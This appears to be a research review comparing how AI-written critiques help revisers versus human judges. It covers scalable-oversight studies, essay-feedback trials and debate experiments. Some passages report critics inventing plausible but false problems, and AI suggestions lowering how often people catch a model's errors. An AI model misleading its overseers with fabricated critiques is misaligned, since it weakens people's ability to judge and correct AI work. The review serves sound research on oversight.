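To find out whether the ICLR reviews had improved, Thakkar and colleagues showed two AI researchers 100 pairs of reviews, without saying which version was the original. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But all 100 pairs came from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Most reviewers who got feedback made no changes, so the 89% does not describe its average effect. The researchers also did not rate the reviews that people in the control group had updated on their own, which might have improved too.

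The randomly assigned groups allow some fair comparisons. Being selected for feedback made reviews about 14 words longer on average. Paper authors' replies were 6% longer, and the reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues see this as a sign of greater engagement, which is plausible, but a longer discussion isn't necessarily a better one. The share of papers accepted did not change significantly.

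Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, scored every draft and revision, which makes their trial the best evidence here on quality. It took place in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students, who wrote two essays on subjects such as the effects of a minimum price for almond milk. For each, they handed in a draft, got comments from a teaching assistant, and handed in a revision. The trial covered 1,366 essays, counting drafts and revisions separately.

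In this trial, teaching assistants critiqued essays with help from an AI system called FeedbackWriter. For each marking criterion, the system highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion, and drafted a comment. The comment box stayed empty until the teaching assistant inserted the suggestion or wrote something else. About half of the final comments started as AI suggestions, and the teaching assistants overruled 11.3% of the system's judgements.

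For the first essay, Lu and colleagues randomly chose which of the 11 assistants would have the AI suggestions. They swapped the groups for the second essay, so every assistant worked both ways. Without the suggestions, assistants still had the same criteria and a collection of comments from earlier years. These are the average scores:

| Feedback from | Draft | Revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
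| Assistant with AI suggestions | 47% | 69% | 23 points |
| Assistant alone | 50% | 67% | 17 points |

(The first gain doesn't exactly match the difference between the scores because of rounding.) After adjusting for the quality of the drafts and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate that the AI suggestions raised the revisions' scores by 5 points. No group revised without feedback, so we can't tell how much of the 17 or 23 points the students would have gained alone, but we can still compare the two kinds of critic.

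Lu and colleagues report the benefit as an effect size of 0.50, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. That seems high. The revisions' scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the 5-point benefit is about 0.3 standard deviations, which would move a student to about the 62nd percentile. They presumably calculated the larger figure from the smaller variation that remains after the adjustments.

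A more serious concern is the scoring. GPT-4o judged the essays against the same criteria for both the suggestions and the final scores. If it wrongly decided that a student had left something out, an assistant might pass that on, and the student would earn marks for adding it. An assistant working alone would follow their own judgement, and the student would get no credit where that differed from the model's. The scoring therefore probably favoured the essays with AI-assisted feedback. An expert who marked 60 of the essays agreed with the model on 84.6% of the criteria, which leaves some room for this bias. Having people mark the revisions without knowing which feedback the students had received would show whether it occurred.

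Lu and colleagues chose the AI scores partly because marks varied a lot between assistants. That is a reasonable worry, but inconsistent marking mostly makes a real effect harder to detect, while a scorer that judges work the same way as the critic can make an effect appear where there is none.

The gain is less likely to come from students copying answers, because the system was instructed to ask guiding questions, such as who bears the burden of a tax, without revealing the answer. Several assistants said their own comments tended to give answers away. According to an automatic analysis, 93% of the AI-assisted criticisms left the student something to work out, compared with 82% of those that assistants wrote alone.

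The students with AI-assisted feedback also received more comments, averaging 10.5 on the first draft of the first essay and 15.1 on the first draft of the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 for the others. Assistants said that the system caught mistakes they had missed. So the benefit may have come from finding more faults, describing them better, or both. The assistants spent about as long on each essay with or without the system, so the benefit did not come from extra time.

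### Whether people do better next time

The day after the revisions were due, the economics students could take an extra-credit quiz on the same ideas. The graders did not know which kind of feedback each student had received. Students with AI-assisted feedback averaged 59%, and the others averaged 56%.

Even this small difference seems to come from the mix of quizzes. Students scored about 35 points lower on the second quiz than on the first, and the second quiz made up 59% of the quizzes in the group without AI suggestions but only 49% in the group with them. That alone would produce a gap of about 3 points. After adjusting for which quiz students took and the quality of their essays, Lu and colleagues found no significant difference.

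The adjustment could have hidden only a little learning. It compared students whose revisions were equally good, so it would miss anything they learned by writing a better revision. But a revision that scored 10 points higher went with a quiz score only about 0.9 points higher, so the 5 points from the AI suggestions would correspond to less than half a point on the quiz.

Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives students too little practice, because they usually apply each idea only once. A quiz may also miss what a student has learned about writing an economic analysis. Half the students had AI-assisted feedback on their first essay, so a tester could look for this learning by comparing the two halves' first drafts of the second essay, which everyone wrote before getting comments on it.

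Wang and colleagues followed the arXiv authors for a year. Among those who had hardly used AI in their writing before, a detection program estimated that AI had written or altered 15.0% of the text in the feedback group's later abstracts, compared with 14.2% in the control group's. Such programs make many mistakes, but random assignment should make them about equally common in both groups. The emails therefore seem to have made people slightly more likely to write with AI, though nobody measured whether their later papers were better.

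## What the test shows about critiques written for human judges

Many people who read a critique want to know whether the work is sound and don't plan to revise it. An editor may be deciding whether to publish a paper. A contractor may be rating a chatbot's answer so that the developer can train the chatbot on the rating.

McAleese and colleagues treat this as a separate line of research. Work on self-correction uses critiques to improve a model's final answer, while work on scalable oversight uses them to help a person judge the answer correctly. A natural measure of the second use is:

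judging gain = share of correct verdicts with the critique − share of correct verdicts without it

Revision gain measures only indirectly how well a critique helps a human judge. Critiques that help a reviser often help a judge too, since both benefit from an accurate account of a serious, fixable fault. But a critique can also help one and be useless or harmful to the other.

### Where the two uses come apart

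Some flaws cannot be repaired. Suppose a draft claims to prove a theorem and the critic supplies a counterexample. The theorem is false, so no revision can prove it, and the revision gain is zero. But the counterexample is all a judge needs to reject the proof. The people who wrote training data for Saunders and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they found some answers too poor to refine and marked them for complete rewriting.

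A critique gets no credit on this test for pointing out a fault that the reviser would have fixed anyway. In the trials by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the inserted faults without feedback. If it would have fixed the database command that deletes every account, a complaint about that command gets no credit, even though someone deciding whether to run the original command badly needs the warning.

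A reviser may also detect faults that no critique mentions. Saunders and colleagues had models choose the better of two summaries by estimating how likely each was to contain flaws. They compared this with a choice based on the models' written critiques, which people rated for validity and severity. Choosing by the models' own estimates gave better summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. On some simpler tasks, such as addition, the critiques did better. A reviser can act on a fault it detects without describing it, but a human judge has only the draft and the critique.

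A critique can improve the work without explaining the fault. For the function that opens files in /safedir, a critic might write only "Check the edge cases." A good reviser rereads the code, notices that symlinks get through, and fixes the problem. The revision gain is large, but a person who has to approve the code learns almost nothing from the critique, because the critic could have written the same thing about a sound function.

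Suppose the function is already correct and uses both realpath and commonpath. The critic claims that commonpath compares characters, so files in /safedir_old can still be opened. This is false, since commonpath compares whole folder names. A reviser who knows that returns the code unchanged, so the gain is zero, the same as if the critic had approved the code. But a manager who doesn't know Python may believe the critic and reject the function.

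### Finding a planted flaw

Saunders and colleagues tested directly whether critiques help people find faults. They gave people a long passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to write as many criticisms of the summary as they could. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more faults. However, they might just have been accepting bad criticisms. To check, the researchers used summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a serious flaw that was hard to spot. The author of each summary recorded the flaw, then checked whether other people had found it and whether their other criticisms were valid:

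| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Each figure in the first row has a standard error of 5 points, so if we treat the groups as independent, the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error. With help, people found more real faults without a noticeable rise in the share of false ones, but they still missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

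This experiment measures whether a person notices a particular fault. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone could repair the fault, or whether a capable reviser would have fixed it unaided. Vague advice counts only if it leads the person to the fault. A revision test would not show whether the person noticed it, because that test scores only the rewritten summary.

But people who find a flaw can still reach the wrong verdict. The critiques lowered people's average rating of ordinary model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The raters may have become more accurate or just harsher, and nobody had reliable correct ratings to compare theirs with. In an earlier experiment that came closer to testing judgment, Saunders and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two summaries, then compared their choices with those of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved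 the choices significantly, but the improvement from model critiques was small enough to be noise.

### Help that misleads the judge

McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on answers from real ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

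Some of that difference probably comes from selection, because the critic had picked the answers behind the 24%. A contractor believing an invented problem would also have counted as a success. McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

The best recent evidence of this danger comes from help of a different kind. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short reason. The majority answers of groups of three people were right this often:

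| Questions | Without help | With suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those that Sonnet got wrong by itself | 36.7% | 20.6% |

People caught far fewer of Sonnet's errors, but accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions that Sonnet got right, so the average hardly moved. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison is observational, and a critique may not have the same effect as a suggested answer. But a tester who measures judging gain should still report it separately for cases where the critic is right and where it is wrong.

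*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to be persuasive misled the judges no more than plain ones did. The effect may be a different size for critiques, because a critique argues against an answer and these explanations supported one.

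The form of the help seems to matter a lot. Bridgers and colleagues gave people an AI fact-checking assistant, and people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and reasoning. When it showed only search results and quoted evidence, it helped people when its own verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking study, people relied on wrong advice no more with explanations tied closely to the evidence than with no explanation.

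A critique for a judge should therefore probably point to something the judge can check. A reviser often needs to know what to change, so the same critique may not be the best one for them. The best form may also vary with experience. Bridgers and colleagues found that as people got more practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI judges decide whether stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems were correct. The judge heard either from the answer's author alone or from both the author and a critic. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two.

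In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that judging gain depends on the judge much as revision gain depends on the reviser.

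### Measuring both uses on the same critiques

No published experiment seems to give the same critiques to both human judges and revisers and compare the results. Saunders and colleagues studied both uses on the same kind of summary, but in separate experiments. *EnGRICH* trains a model to judge answers and also scores the model's critiques by the revisions that follow, but does not test whether the critiques help people judge. Reux and colleagues recommend measuring a critic's verdicts and its guidance separately, because a critic that scores well can give poor guidance, and vice versa.

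The nearest substitute is to compare the critic's own verdicts with the revisions it produces. Xi and colleagues report both for several critics, and the rankings sometimes disagree. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, these were the results for two critics with 3 billion parameters:

| Training of the critic | Revisions right | Critic's verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 46.5% | 62.0% |
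| Imitation, then rewards based on revisions | 51.2% | 58.4% |

The critic whose critiques led to better revisions gave worse verdicts. The differences are small, but the same reversal appeared with larger models on GSM8K. By contrast, the critic that Tang and colleagues trained by imitation for *RefCritic* gave good verdicts, but the revisions based on its critiques barely improved.

A critic's verdict is only a stand-in for its effect on a person. AI judges would be cheaper than people, but they may react to arguments differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they followed a debate about the answer. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

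A direct test would start with a mix of sound and faulty drafts and one critique of each. Some people would judge the drafts with the critiques and others without, while a reviser used the same critiques to revise the drafts. If the critics that helped the judges most also produced the largest improvements attributable to their critiques, testers could use revision as a cheap substitute for human trials.

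### A weak critic with a stronger reviser

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin and colleagues study critics that are weaker than the model they criticise. They first had a small model criticise a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. They used GPQA science questions, AIME mathematics problems and IFEval, where a program can check whether the model followed instructions. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct final answer.

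| Problems | 1 fresh answer | 1 revision | 16 fresh answers | 8 revisions | 16 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 88.1 | 90.8 |
| AIME | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

Comparing 16 fresh answers with eight revisions is fairer than comparing them with 16, because each revision also needs a draft. On that comparison, the weak critic's pipeline still did better on GPQA and IFEval and was one problem behind on AIME. But the test didn't include revision without a critique, so some or all of the benefit may have come from giving the larger model a draft to improve.

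The critiques may not account for much of the result, either. Jin and colleagues also used a critique of one random attempt at a problem to revise every attempt at that problem. With 16 revisions, this method still solved 87.4% of the GPQA problems and 88.5% of the IFEval ones. Either the critiques gave general advice that suited many attempts, or the attempts shared the same faults, or the larger model didn't need the critiques.

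Jin and colleagues then used the weak critic to train the larger model, keeping only critiques that passed both an outcome check (the revision is correct) and a rubric check (the critique is relevant and useful).

Jin and colleagues added the rubric check because a correct revision can follow a critique that did nothing to cause it. The outcome check doesn't require an improvement, so if the draft was already right and the reviser left it alone, any critique of it would pass, including a false one. However, they don't report what happens without the rubric check, or say who or what applies it.

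The larger model then learned to answer without a critique as it would have after reading one. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, its average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training, so the evidence of lasting improvement on GPQA is weak.

Neither check measures whether the critique would help a judge. The outcome check would reject a counterexample to a false theorem, because no correct revision could follow it.

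The outcome check also needs an answer key. The key shows which revisions are correct, however convincing the critique sounds, so critiques that lead the reviser to a wrong answer can be kept out of the training data. It also lets a tester count a problem as solved when only one of 16 answers is right. Jin and colleagues are interested in work that people cannot fully verify, but all their experiments use problems whose answers a person or program can check.

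Without an answer key, a person would have to decide whether each revision was correct, and might be misled by the same argument that misled the reviser. The rubric check could still remove irrelevant critiques. But a critique would be safer to rely on if it included a witness of the kind Marro and colleagues describe, such as an input that makes a program fail.
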